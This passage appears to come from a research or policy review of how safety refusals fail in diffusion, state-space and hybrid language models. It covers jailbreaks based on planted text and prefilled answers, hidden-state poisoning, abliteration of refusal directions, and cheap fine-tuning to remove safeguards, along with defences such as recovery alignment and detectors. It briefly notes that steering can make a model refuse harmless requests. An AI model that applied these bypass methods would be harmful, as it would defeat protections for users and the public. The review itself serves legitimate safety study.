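| Three quarters | 41.9 | 29.7 | 60.4 | 5.1 |

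The start of the answer still matters most, as it does in autoregressive models. But placing an agreement three quarters of the way through the answer raised LLaDA's rate from 1.3% to 29.7%, even though the model hadn't yet written any of the text before it. An autoregressive model has already written most of its answer by that point, so tests designed for autoregressive models have no equivalent. Dream was much less sensitive to phrases late in the answer. This may be due to its autoregressive origins, though comparing one pair of models can't establish that.

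Xie and colleagues found instead that the later a phrase was placed in LLaDA's answer, the more often the answer was harmful. They tested 100 harmful questions, placing phrases at the first token and at four later points from the 40th token to the 160th. With a phrase at the start, LLaDA often agreed and then quickly returned to a refusal.

Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase at every position, whereas Xie and colleagues used an agreement at the start and wording such as "The next step is" further on. Xie and colleagues' result therefore mixes the effects of position and wording, and a phrase that implies earlier steps may be harder to turn into a refusal. They also used a different judge and counted an answer as harmful only if it scored above 3 on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues' design is the better test of position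 alone, but both studies found that a phrase placed in the middle of an answer can undo a refusal.

Wang and colleagues also examined why trained models sometimes fail without any added phrase. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some point the model's top prediction for one of the opening positions. The sampler fixed such a word in only 4.1% of those answers, compared with 98% of safe ones. The refusal signal lasted about 7 consecutive passes in unsafe answers and 21 in safe ones. Dream showed the same pattern. In many failures, then, a refusal word was the top prediction for a time but lost that place before the sampler fixed it.

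Wang and colleagues therefore tried a repair that needs no retraining. They changed the sampler to lock in a refusal word once the signal has stayed strong for three passes. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Dream's attack success rate fell from 10% to 5.3% and LLaDA's from 28.8% to 23.3%. LLaDA's score on school mathematics barely changed, but its failure rate on another set of harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 1.6%.

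A clinic could add this repair to a model it has already downloaded, though an attacker would simply leave it out.

### Do older attacks work less well?

He et al. argue that diffusion gives a model some natural resistance to jailbreaks designed for autoregressive models. They tested LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 (a version with further training) and Dream on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and the 400 in HarmBench. On HarmBench, each attack succeeded less often against the diffusion models than against GPT-4o, a closed autoregressive model from OpenAI.

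Their explanation is that repeated passes filter out unsafe text. They define a draft's distance from safety, D, as the probability that it will not lead to a safe answer, and assume that each pass multiplies this distance by some factor α below 1. If an attack leaves a draft with D = 0.8 and α is 0.9 in each of 32 passes, the final value is

0.8 × 0.9³² ≈ 0.03.

If α is 0.99, the final value is about 0.58, so the protection depends on α staying well below 1. He and colleagues estimated D by checking sampled answers for safety-related phrases, and found that it fell over successive passes for several attacks. They assumed the steady reduction based on those measurements and did not prove it for diffusion models in general.

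Their clearest numerical comparison is also weaker than it looks. An attack that automatically searches for effective prompt wording succeeded against LLaDA-1.5 16% of the time, compared with about 50% for the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. But the Llama figure comes from another study, and the attack was built for autoregressive models. When Yamabe and Sakuma properly adapted the same kind of attack to diffusion models, its success rate on LLaDA-1.5 rose from 12.5% to 49.5%. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore have come from using an attack that wasn't designed for diffusion models.

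Some of the protection may also come from the model's limited ability. Against one attack that rewrites requests automatically, LLaDA gave no recognisable refusal 66% of the time, but the evaluator judged only 18% of its answers to be successful attacks. The gap may consist of refusals in unusual words, answers to a question that the rewriting had changed, or attempts to help that were too poor to count. If poor answers account for much of it, a more capable diffusion model would lose that protection. Developers would then learn more by measuring what the model can do without its refusals, as supporters of testing without safeguards recommend.

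Other teams found much less resistance. In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, the same rewriting attack succeeded against LLaDA 44% of the time. Xie and colleagues ran eight existing attacks on the same model, and each succeeded 64% to 80% of the time according to their own judge. Judges, settings and versions of an attack vary between studies, so these numbers can't be ranked precisely. Still, a developer who relied on natural resistance would take a considerable risk.

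He and colleagues also found a way around this resistance. Disguising a request within ordinary-looking material succeeded 86% of the time on LLaDA and 33% on Dream, and worked on 5 of 10 requests to Gemini Diffusion, a closed Google model. For these attacks, the 32 passes combined produced almost no reduction, which fits the theory that the filter works only when the model detects the harm as it writes.

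### Architecture or weak safety training?

A diffusion model might give harmful answers because of how it generates text or because its developers did little safety training. As released, MMaDA gave harmful answers to 79.7% of the plain requests in JailbreakBench, while LLaDA did so for 2%. Both are masked diffusion models, so the architecture alone can't explain the gap.

Yamabe and Sakuma retrained both models in two ways. The first was ordinary safety training, in which every answer starts as a row of blanks and safer, more useful answers score higher. The second was their own fix, recovery alignment, in which each answer starts from a draft that already contains words from a harmful answer. Each draft contains only a few of these words at first, and more are gradually added as training continues, because the model learns poorly if it is given very bad drafts too early.

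They then tested the models on plain requests and on drafts that already contained words from a harmful answer by the 16th of 128 passes. The figures are the percentages of answers that were harmful.

| Model | Training | Plain requests | Harmful words in the draft by pass 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMaDA | As released | 79.7 | 98.3 |
| MMaDA | Ordinary safety training added | 2.0 | 80.7 |
| MMaDA | Recovery alignment added | 3.3 | 34.3 |
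| LLaDA | As released | 2.0 | 88.7 |
| LLaDA | Ordinary safety training added | 1.7 | 76.7 |
| LLaDA | Recovery alignment added | 0.0 | 8.3 |

Ordinary safety training almost eliminated MMaDA's failures on plain requests, so those failures were a training problem that any standard test would have revealed. The training helped much less with the damaged drafts, and both models still failed on more than three quarters of them. A developer who tested only plain requests would have seen a failure rate of 2% or less.

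Adding a single harmful word to LLaDA's draft in the first pass raised its rate of harmful responses from 2% to about 20%. An attacker doesn't need access to the draft, though. Yamabe and Sakuma's adapted attack used only the prompt and succeeded against the original LLaDA 58% of the time. Recovery alignment reduced that to 11%.

The remedy closely resembles the one Qi and colleagues proposed for autoregressive models, which also trains the model to recover from a harmful start. Both kinds of model share the same underlying weakness, because developers trained them to refuse from a clean start but not after harmful text had already appeared. In a diffusion model that text can appear anywhere in the draft, so both the training and the tests have to cover harmful text in any position.

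Recovery alignment has limits. After this training, LLaDA's average score on 11 general benchmarks stayed about the same, but its score on one programming test fell from 22.0% to 17.1%. When the draft contained harmful words by pass 32, the trained model still failed half the time. An older attack that disguises the request succeeded 72% of the time after the training, down from 93%.

Xie and colleagues train the model to place a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens of its answer. In their own tests, this reduced the success rates of the eight attacks on LLaDA to below 15%. Applying the same training to the opening words left success rates of roughly 22% to 36%. The training took about 12 minutes on two graphics processors. Yamabe and Sakuma tested the method and found it less effective. When the draft contained harmful words by pass 16, the method reduced LLaDA's failure rate only from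 89% to 80%.

Neither method would stop someone from retraining the weights, so both mainly protect people who use products built on the model.

### Token order and answer length

Raising the limit on answer length can weaken a diffusion model's refusals without any attack. When Mo and colleagues asked for answers of up to 256 tokens, plain harmful requests produced harmful answers about 1% of the time. At 1,024 tokens, the rate was about 14%. A refusal rate measured on short answers may therefore not hold for long ones, and a business that raises the limit to get fuller answers could make its product less safe without noticing. Mo and colleagues tested only diffusion models, so their result doesn't show whether the same happens in autoregressive models.

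The order in which the model filled its blanks made no difference for plain requests, with at most 2% harmful answers in all six orders tested. It did matter when the researchers planted text around the blanks. When misleading text appeared only at the end, filling from right to left produced the most harmful answers on one set of requests, at 54%, compared with 35% for the best order. With planted text at both ends, left to right was worst, at 90%. Random order looked safer mainly because its answers were of poor quality. No order was safest in every condition, so a tester can't assume that results for one order hold for the others.

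Even when the planted text warned about the consequences of the request, LLaDA gave harmful answers 36% of the time on one set. The model may have treated the warning as a sign that harmful instructions came before it, and filled the gap with such instructions.

The models protected privacy poorly even under normal conditions. In 500 tests, they played a database manager and received requests for private information. Without any planted text, Dream leaked it in 31% of tests and LLaDA-1.5 in 55%. The average leak rate across the four models ranged from 23% with right-to-left generation to 54% with random-order generation. The same models refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so their safety training probably included little about privacy.

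To test fairness, Mo and colleagues gave the models 200 records, split equally between men and women, asked which people earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared the errors for the two groups. An automated search for the worst combinations of settings and planted text found substantial weaknesses in fairness, safety and privacy.

### Detecting a failure before the answer is complete

A diffusion model makes guesses for the whole answer before it fixes a word, so its inclination to refuse is measurable from the start. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, calculate

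R = (total probability of refusal words) / (total probability of agreement words)

across all the blanks. If words such as "sorry" and "cannot" have a total probability of 0.30, and words such as "sure" and "here" have 0.05, then R is 6. Harmful requests had ratios 5 to 11 times as high as harmless ones. Given one request of each kind picked at random, the harmful one had the higher ratio 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the model.

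This measure failed when requests contained planted text. Those requests usually had a lower ratio than harmless ones, so there was little sign that the model would refuse. Bach and colleagues conclude that known attacks either hide the nature of the request at the start or push the draft towards harm partway through.

They compare safety training to shaping a landscape with two valleys, one for safe answers and one for harmful ones, separated by a ridge. An attack that crosses the ridge has to change the model's probabilities quickly, and under some simplifying assumptions they prove a minimum for the total change:

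total change ≥ 4δ² / (T × M × G²).

Here δ is how far the balance between refusal and agreement lies on each side of the ridge, T is the time the crossing takes, M is the largest number of blanks during the crossing, and G is how sensitive the balance is to changes in the probabilities. Training that doubles δ therefore quadruples the minimum. Bach and colleagues add two signals that track these changes from pass to pass, to catch attacks that the starting ratio misses.

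In the stress tests of known attacks, every variant that went undetected by all three signals also failed to produce harmful content. New attacks may avoid detection and still produce harmful content, and the signals help only where someone chooses to run them.

### What converted models inherit

*Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) explains that existing methods for converting an autoregressive model to a diffusion model start from the original weights and change, for example, the training objective, attention pattern or sampling procedure. The paper's own method also keeps the new model's internal representations close to the original's. This might preserve more of the original model's refusals, along with their weaknesses.

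There is direct evidence that both safeguards and attacks carry over to converted diffusion models. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) found that two models converted from Qwen2.5, Dream and one other, had inherited Qwen2.5's internal safety mechanism. An attack based on Qwen2.5 raised Dream's rate of harmful answers from 1.9% to 73.2%.

This is good evidence for testing without safeguards. Someone with the weights can use knowledge of the old model against the new one, so the conversion offers little protection. It also partly supports the argument against special tests, because some of what developers know about the original model still applies.

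A converted model can also have new weaknesses. Dream was converted from an autoregressive model, yet planted text made it give harmful answers 90% of the time in He and colleagues' tests. Whether a model was converted also doesn't predict how well it resists attacks. When Mo and colleagues placed a short misleading text after the blanks, LLaDA gave harmful answers to 73% of one set of requests, Dream to 11% and LLaDA-MoE to 9%. LLaDA and LLaDA-MoE both learned diffusion from scratch, but LLaDA-MoE's result is much closer to Dream's. A test result for one diffusion model is therefore a poor guide to how another will perform.

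### Would older tests have found these failures?

The strongest evidence for diffusion-specific testing would be a model that does well on existing tests and badly on a new one. The JailbreakBench results from He and colleagues come close, because one team tested both models on the same requests.

| Test | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 15% | 0% |
| Two older attacks that reword requests automatically | 12% and 18% | 5% and 8% |
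| An older attack that disguises requests | 63% | 11% |
| Text planted among the blanks | 81% | 90% |

An older attack succeeded against LLaDA 63% of the time, so a developer could have seen that the model was unsafe without a diffusion-specific test. This supports opponents of a special requirement, who could reasonably ask developers to run the existing tests properly first. Against Dream, however, the older attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, and only the test designed for diffusion exposed the much larger weakness.

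One conflicting result needs explaining before a regulator relies on that 90%. Using the same planted-text attack on the same 100 requests, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of only 8% for LLaDA and 5% for Dream, while Yamabe and Sakuma measured 92% for LLaDA. The two teams used different judges, but that can't fully explain the gap. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 95% of LLaDA's safe answers followed a stock refusal pattern, while He and colleagues found no refusal phrase in 95% of LLaDA's answers. LLaDA must have written very different text in these two studies, probably because the teams set up the attack differently. A required test would have to specify that setup in detail.

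Even if the higher figure is right, a skilled attacker with Dream's weights could instead use the weakness it inherited from Qwen2.5, so the planted-text result matters mainly for less skilled attackers and for products that let users edit a draft. The most informative next step for DiffusionGemma would be to run the older attacks on it and Gemma 4 with the same judge, then test DiffusionGemma with planted text and longer answers. If the older attacks already expose its main weaknesses, a test designed for diffusion models would add little.

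## Do safeguards work the same way in state-space and hybrid models?

State-space and hybrid models write from left to right, so an attacker cannot plant text ahead of the words being written, as is possible with a diffusion model. The main doubt is whether a safety instruction read thousands of words earlier may be lost from the model's fixed-size memory. Experiments show that pure state-space models can lose information this way and that hybrids mostly keep it, but those experiments measured recall of ordinary text. There is less evidence on refusals, but it suggests that they work much as they do in transformers.

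### How a fixed-size memory fades

At every token, a state-space layer updates its memory, called the state, and reads an output from it:

new state = A × old state + B × input

output = C × new state

A sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, B sets how much of the new token it adds, and C sets what it passes on to the rest of the model. In a real model, the state is a large array of numbers and A, B and C are matrices, but a single number is enough to show the effect.

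Suppose A is 0.9, and B and C are both 1. A clinic opens a conversation with the instruction "never recommend a dose", which we treat as a single input of 1, with every later token as 0. The state is 1 after the instruction, 0.9 one token later and 0.81 two tokens later. After 10 tokens it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and after 50 it is about 0.005. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) describes the state in general as a weighted sum of all past inputs, with weights that decay according to A.

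With a fixed A, a model would lose important and trivial text at the same rate. Mamba avoids this by computing A and B separately for each token. If 50 tokens of small talk each set A to 0.99, about 0.61 of the instruction remains. If the next three tokens each set A to 0.2, only 0.61 × 0.2³, or about 0.005, is left. Those three tokens shrink the remaining instruction about as much as 50 tokens did under the fixed rule.

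Newer designs differ in the details. For example, Gated DeltaNet also erases selected content from the state, as *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) explains.

### Which safeguards depend on memory

The state holds only what the model has read. Refusals learned in training are stored in the weights, which don't change as the conversation gets longer. The risk is therefore greatest for rules written into the prompt, such as the clinic's ban on recommending doses.

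A trained refusal can still depend on something said earlier. Suppose a user writes that they want to hurt a neighbour, chats about other things for an hour, and then asks how the neighbour's type of lock works. A model that no longer retains the first message may answer instead of refusing.

Hybrids keep some attention layers partly to prevent such losses. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) concludes that fixed-memory layers are good at using knowledge and very recent text, but that models need attention to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. If so, a hybrid would retrieve the clinic's rule mostly through its attention layers.

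However, *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that a hybrid's fixed-memory layers build the query that attention uses to search the earlier text, so attention is not an independent backup. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a hybrid on step-by-step reasoning can break its long-range recall. A clinic that fine-tuned a hybrid might make the model worse at recalling the clinic's instructions without affecting its trained refusals, though the paper is about recall in general, not safety rules.

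### Mamba against Pythia

In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (January 2026), Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester asked whether a short phrase could make a model lose what it had read. They proved that a short sequence can overwrite most of a model's hidden state if the tokens shrink the old content enough, and then tested the idea on real models.

Each prompt contained the abstract of one scientific paper, a disruptive phrase, six other abstracts, and two true-or-false questions about the first. There were 120 target abstracts and seven phrases, along with a version that had no phrase. The score was

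(accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5,

with negative results counted as zero, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

The researchers mainly compared Mamba with the transformer Pythia, each with 2.8 billion parameters and trained on the same public dataset. They also included SmolLM3, a more capable transformer, and Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid from AI21 in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers.

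| Model | Type | No phrase | Average with a phrase | Worst phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | State-space | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Pythia | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3 | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

Mamba lost more than 60% of its score, but its score was low to begin with. Without a phrase, it answered 61.5% of the questions correctly across all versions of the prompt. Five of the seven phrases lowered that by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the other two had no statistically significant effect.

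Pythia is a weaker control than it appears. Its score of 0.033 means it was right less than 52% of the time, so a phrase could hardly have made it worse. SmolLM3 shows that a capable transformer can withstand the phrases, but unlike Mamba, it was trained to follow instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no instruction-tuned Mamba model of similar size. Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model with 7 billion parameters that does follow instructions, would be good to test next.

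The position of an instruction also mattered. Mamba's average score with a phrase was 0.12 when the prompt opened with a warning to ignore any request to forget, and 0.17 when a reminder of the target abstract came just before the questions. A business using such a model might do better to repeat its safety rules near the end of a long prompt, although the experiment did not test safety rules.

Neither Mamba nor Pythia had been fine-tuned, so neither had safety training. The study therefore can't show whether a state-space model refuses less reliably than a transformer. It also can't show how long a safety rule lasts in an ordinary conversation. To find out, researchers could give both kinds of model the same safety training, place a rule at the start of the prompt, and request something forbidden after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens of harmless text.

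### What happened in the hybrids

Jamba's near-perfect scores suggest that a few attention layers can make up for a damaged state. Le Mercier and colleagues found one sequence that lowered Jamba's score to chance level, but it did the same to Pythia, a transformer, so the drop can't be attributed to the state-space layers.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, with 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, also held up well. It scored 0.89 without a phrase and at least 0.90 with six of the seven phrases, but 0.68 with the other. The researchers did not search for phrases aimed specifically at Nemotron. When they ran such a search on Mamba-2 by itself, 37 of the 95 phrases they tried lowered its score from an already low 0.117 to zero.

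The evidence against Jamba comes from a separate test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material the model is asked to process. Adding a disruptive phrase raised the attack's success score on Jamba from 0.49 to 0.74. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.51, and on a 70-billion-parameter one, it fell from 0.27 to 0.17.

Le Mercier and colleagues treat this as a weakness specific to state-space layers, but their results leave room for doubt. One component of the disruptive text, used alone, multiplied the attack's success by about 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama. The larger Llama did better against the full text because another component weakened the attack. Jamba and the Llama models were also trained differently, which could explain much of the gap.

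A second paper, *SpectralGuard* (2026), also treats forced forgetting as an attack on state-space models and reports that its results extend to hybrids. It proposes monitoring a number that reflects how quickly the state fades. Le Mercier's group built its own detector, which performed very well on documents for screening job applicants. Both methods would help mainly in hosted products.

### Refusals across architectures

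*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of refusals. The models tested include RWKV-6, which uses a different kind of fixed-size memory from Mamba's, and the hybrid Zamba2. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model answered, first when the requests were made plainly and then under a common jailbreak that pushes the model to begin by agreeing.

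| Model | Type | Plain request | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Transformer | 26.5 | 98.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | State-space | 10.5 | 98.0 |
| RWKV-6 | Other fixed memory | 3.0 | 47.5 |
| Zamba2-7B | Hybrid | 8.9 | 31.7 |

The two transformers have the highest and lowest figures in each column. Architecture is thus a poor guide to how well these models refuse, and the developers' safety training probably matters more. An ordinary jailbreak test would also have exposed Falcon-Mamba's weakness. But the comparison is small, since RWKV-6 and Zamba2 each had only one safety-trained version to test, and the RWKV-6 jailbreak figure comes from 40 requests.

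Bosco and Srinivasan also examined how the models represent refusal internally. In a transformer, the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests gives a pattern that largely controls refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan took this pattern from Llama, translated it into Falcon-Mamba's internal coordinates and removed it there. Falcon-Mamba then answered 44.0% of harmful requests, up from 10.5%. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own pattern had about the same effect, and removing a random pattern had almost none.

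In Zamba2, removing the translated pattern from the Mamba layers' output raised the rate from 8.9% to 93.3%, while removing it from the attention layers raised the rate only to 16.7%. The effect in RWKV-6 was less clear, because removing a random pattern also did considerable damage.

These results support testing with the safeguards removed. If refusals have a similar form in both designs, someone who knows how to remove them from a transformer would find it easier to remove them from a state-space model. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that their method could help people remove refusals, particularly in designs that lack established removal tools.

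One added safeguard behaved differently in the hybrid model, Zamba2. The researchers built a detector that uses a model's internal activity to flag harmful requests. At first, it also flagged harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Extra training examples fixed this in the other models, but at Zamba2's Mamba layers the detector still flagged all of these harmless requests. A developer who moved such a detector from a transformer to a hybrid would need to test it again.

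### Are refusals harder to remove from a hybrid?

Alibaba's newer Qwen models are hybrids, while the Qwen2.5 models were transformers, which allows a rough comparison of the two architectures. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) edited the refusals out of older and newer models from four families, using several methods on each. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model refused. The table gives the percentage refused before editing and after the most effective method.

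| Family | Design of newer model | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 and 27 billion | Hybrid | 76.8 → 3.9 | 89.9 → 14.0 |
| Qwen, 7 and 4 billion | Hybrid | 72.1 → 4.7 | 88.5 → 18.0 |
| OLMo, 32 billion | Transformer | 83.2 → 3.6 | 84.1 → 10.8 |
| Gemma, 27 and 31 billion | Transformer | 88.3 → 26.6 | 89.3 → 0.6 |
| Mistral Small, 22 and 24 billion | Transformer | 55.7 → 3.7 | 73.6 → 4.0 |

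Both Qwen hybrids kept more of their refusals than the transformers before them, but so did the newer OLMo model, which is still a transformer. The hybrids also refused more requests to begin with, and their training had changed along with their design. Young does not isolate architecture as a cause, and most of the results come from a single run. The resistance was also limited, since a version of the larger Qwen hybrid that someone else had already published refused only 1.4% of the requests.

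A tester can also leave some of a hybrid's refusals in place without noticing. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) describes a copy of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an NVIDIA hybrid, that was edited to remove refusals. The edit had almost its full intended effect in the attention layers but only about half in the Mamba layers' input weights. The low-precision format that stored those weights rounded most of the change away; the state-space design itself was not the cause. Developers should check that such an edit worked before they measure dangerous capabilities in the edited copy.

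### Do refusals survive conversion?

Developers can convert a transformer into a state-space or hybrid model instead of training one from scratch. The most relevant studies of conversion measured general ability, but not whether the converted model still refuses the requests the original refused. There is some indirect reason to expect that it would in many cases.

In a transformer, a feed-forward layer follows each attention layer and processes every token separately. In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), copying feed-forward weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying attention weights. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also traces refusals mainly to feed-forward layers in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, and finds that these layers act most strongly as the answer begins.

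Some conversions keep the original model's feed-forward layers. The method in *Attention to Mamba* (2026), for example, replaces only the attention part of each layer. If the feed-forward layers produce most of the refusal behavior, much of it might survive the swap. But the method then trains the whole model further, which could weaken the refusals. The argument also doesn't apply to a pure Mamba model, which has no separate feed-forward layers.

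The feed-forward layers can produce a refusal only if the rest of the model still detects that the request is harmful. Conversion could impair this detection, particularly when the harmful part comes early in a long prompt. A developer would therefore need to compare refusals before and after conversion on short and long prompts.

*Stuck on "A"* (2026) shows that conversion can damage a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. After a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters was converted to fixed-memory layers, it had trouble matching its knowledge to the letters of a multiple-choice test. A capability evaluation that relied on those letters would have underestimated the model. The converted model was then trained to adopt a persona without serious losses on 15 benchmark checks. This suggests that a developer could also repeat safety training after conversion, but training a persona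 is different from training refusals, and learning a new behaviour doesn't show that an old one survived.

An older recipe, *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), included training on human preferences as part of the conversion. A developer who follows such a recipe may restore refusals that the conversion weakened. By testing only the finished model, the developer could tell whether it refuses, but not whether it kept the original model's refusals or relearned them.

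### What developers have reported

Published reviews contain little information about how developers of hybrid models test for safety. Neither Casper and colleagues' survey nor Paskov and colleagues' review shows whether any of these developers looked for problems specific to the architecture, and some may have done so without publishing the results.

Le Mercier and colleagues, Young, and Bosco and Srinivasan are outside researchers who studied models after release. None of their three studies covers IBM's Granite 4.0, Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Falcon-H1, a hybrid from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

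Results for one hybrid may not hold for another, because the designs differ. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) explains that Qwen's hybrids alternate between the two kinds of layer, while Falcon's run attention and a state-space path side by side within each block. Attention also makes up one layer in eight in Jamba, about one in four in Kimi K3, and about one in five in Nemotron 3 Nano, counting only its Mamba-2 and attention layers. If attention is what preserves early instructions, Kimi K3 may keep them better than Jamba does, but its developer would have to test that on long conversations.

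## How cheaply safeguards have been removed from open models

Someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can delete a safety rule from the prompt, so they don't need a long conversation to make the model lose track of it. With enough skill and computing power, they can also remove the trained refusals from the weights. Since 2022, people have removed the safeguards from many open models, often for less than the price of a laptop and sometimes for free.

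### Stable Diffusion's separate filter

In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. It starts with random noise and refines the whole picture over many passes, much as a diffusion language model refines a draft. Stable Diffusion could run on a gaming computer, while DALL-E 2, a rival image generator, ran only on OpenAI's servers.

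The image generator's main safeguard was a separate program that checked each finished picture and blanked it out if it looked sexual. The program came with the download, but the generator worked without it. Users could switch the filter off with a small change to the surrounding software, without any training, data or money. Doing so did not reduce picture quality, because it was not part of the model. Casper and colleagues call external filters of this kind trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

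People also trained the model further on pictures they chose. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces such material, counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. It judged almost 3,000 of those it examined to be illegal. Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, released in November 2022, but anyone who preferred the first version could still keep a copy.

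Stable Diffusion was a new design that led to serious harm, but it is weak evidence for architecture-specific testing because the failure of its filter had nothing to do with diffusion. A tester who switched the filter off and asked for sexual images would have found the problem in minutes, and the same test would have worked on any other kind of image generator.

Stable Diffusion was among the best image generators of its time, and the public could download nothing else comparable. Its marginal risk for this kind of misuse was therefore high, even though it was an early release of its type. This makes it a harder case for opponents of special requirements, who expect a new architecture to appear first in a model too weak to be dangerous.

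### A few examples against Llama 2

Meta trained refusals into the weights of Llama 2, which it released in July 2023, so there was no separate program to switch off. Within four months, three research groups had shown how little training it took to undo them:

- Xiangyu Qi's group, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 10 harmful examples. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3% to 50%. With 100 examples, it reached 80%.
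- *Shadow Alignment* (2023) reported that 100 examples and about one hour on a single graphics processor were enough. The method worked on eight models from five organisations, and the models remained helpful on ordinary requests.
- Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor to retrain the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters. It then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests, and its scores on two general benchmarks held up.

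Ten examples could remove the safeguards partly because safety training of this kind mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The attacker only has to train the model to begin its answers differently and doesn't have to teach it anything about weapons or fraud.

Qi's group also removed the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than 20 cents through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Keeping weights closed therefore does not protect a model's safeguards if the provider lets customers retrain it without checks.

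### One direction in the model's activity

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a way to remove a model's refusals without retraining it or using examples of harmful answers. In each of the 13 open chat models they studied, which had up to 72 billion parameters, refusal largely depended on a single pattern of internal activity. Erasing the pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

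Suppose, as a simplification, that two numbers summarise a model's activity, one for the topic of a request and one for how strongly the request warrants refusal. A question about cleaning a kitchen might produce (4, 1), and a question about making a poison from kitchen products might produce (4, 9). If an edit keeps the second number low for every request, the model still represents the topic but loses the signal to refuse. A real model uses thousands of numbers, and the refusal signal is a particular combination of them, called a direction.

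Hobbyists soon turned this finding into ready-made tools and named the process abliteration. Dombrowski and colleagues note that it takes less computing power than fine-tuning, because it involves no training.

Researchers now disagree about whether one direction is enough to describe refusal. *Fool's Gold* cites later work in which refusal in newer models occupies several dimensions and has separate components for different kinds of harm. Even so, refusal may still be easy to remove. Young cites one study in which different refusal directions had nearly identical effects when researchers used them to steer a model. Another study he cites found one dominant direction in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with smaller ones that only adjusted its effect. Removing more directions than necessary also has a drawback, because each removal takes away some of the model's capacity.

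### What removal costs for current models

The amount of data needed has fallen further. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families with 51 harmful requests and matching answers. *Fool's Gold* describes a later method that needs only one prompt and no example answer, and leaves the model about as useful as before.

Hardware is a greater obstacle for the largest models. Dombrowski and colleagues' software can remove the refusals of a model with up to about 300 billion parameters on one server with eight high-end processors, which cloud companies rent by the hour. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at two bytes each, they would take up

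2.8 × 10¹² × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes,

while eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each hold 0.64 terabytes. An attacker would need about nine such servers just to load the model, though storing the weights less precisely would reduce the number. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced attackers to account for most of the misuse risk from tampering with the largest open models.

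CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US Military Academy, describes abliteration at frontier scale as uncertain and warns that it can make a model perform worse. However, the standard method has worked on Kimi K2, an earlier model with a trillion parameters.

Only the first person to remove a model's safeguards pays these costs. Tse and colleagues point out that one modified copy can reach many users. If someone spends $20,000 on removing the refusals and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is $2 per download, and those users need no expertise in training models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

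Bypassing refusals can be cheaper still, because it doesn't require changing the weights. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit, tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by asking for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests. When they started its answer with the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%. They published these results on 9 November, within a week of Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

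FAR.AI had found much the same in DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May. According to its *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. One jailbreak that was already public and had been written for the model's predecessor worked without changes.

Attackers don't need long experience either. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *white box attacks on the best open weight model*, someone who had studied AI safety for little more than a month describes altering the internal activity of Kimi K2.5. The model then answered harmful questions from a standard test set in great detail. This is one person's account, not a controlled study, but it fits the other evidence on how much skill the work takes.

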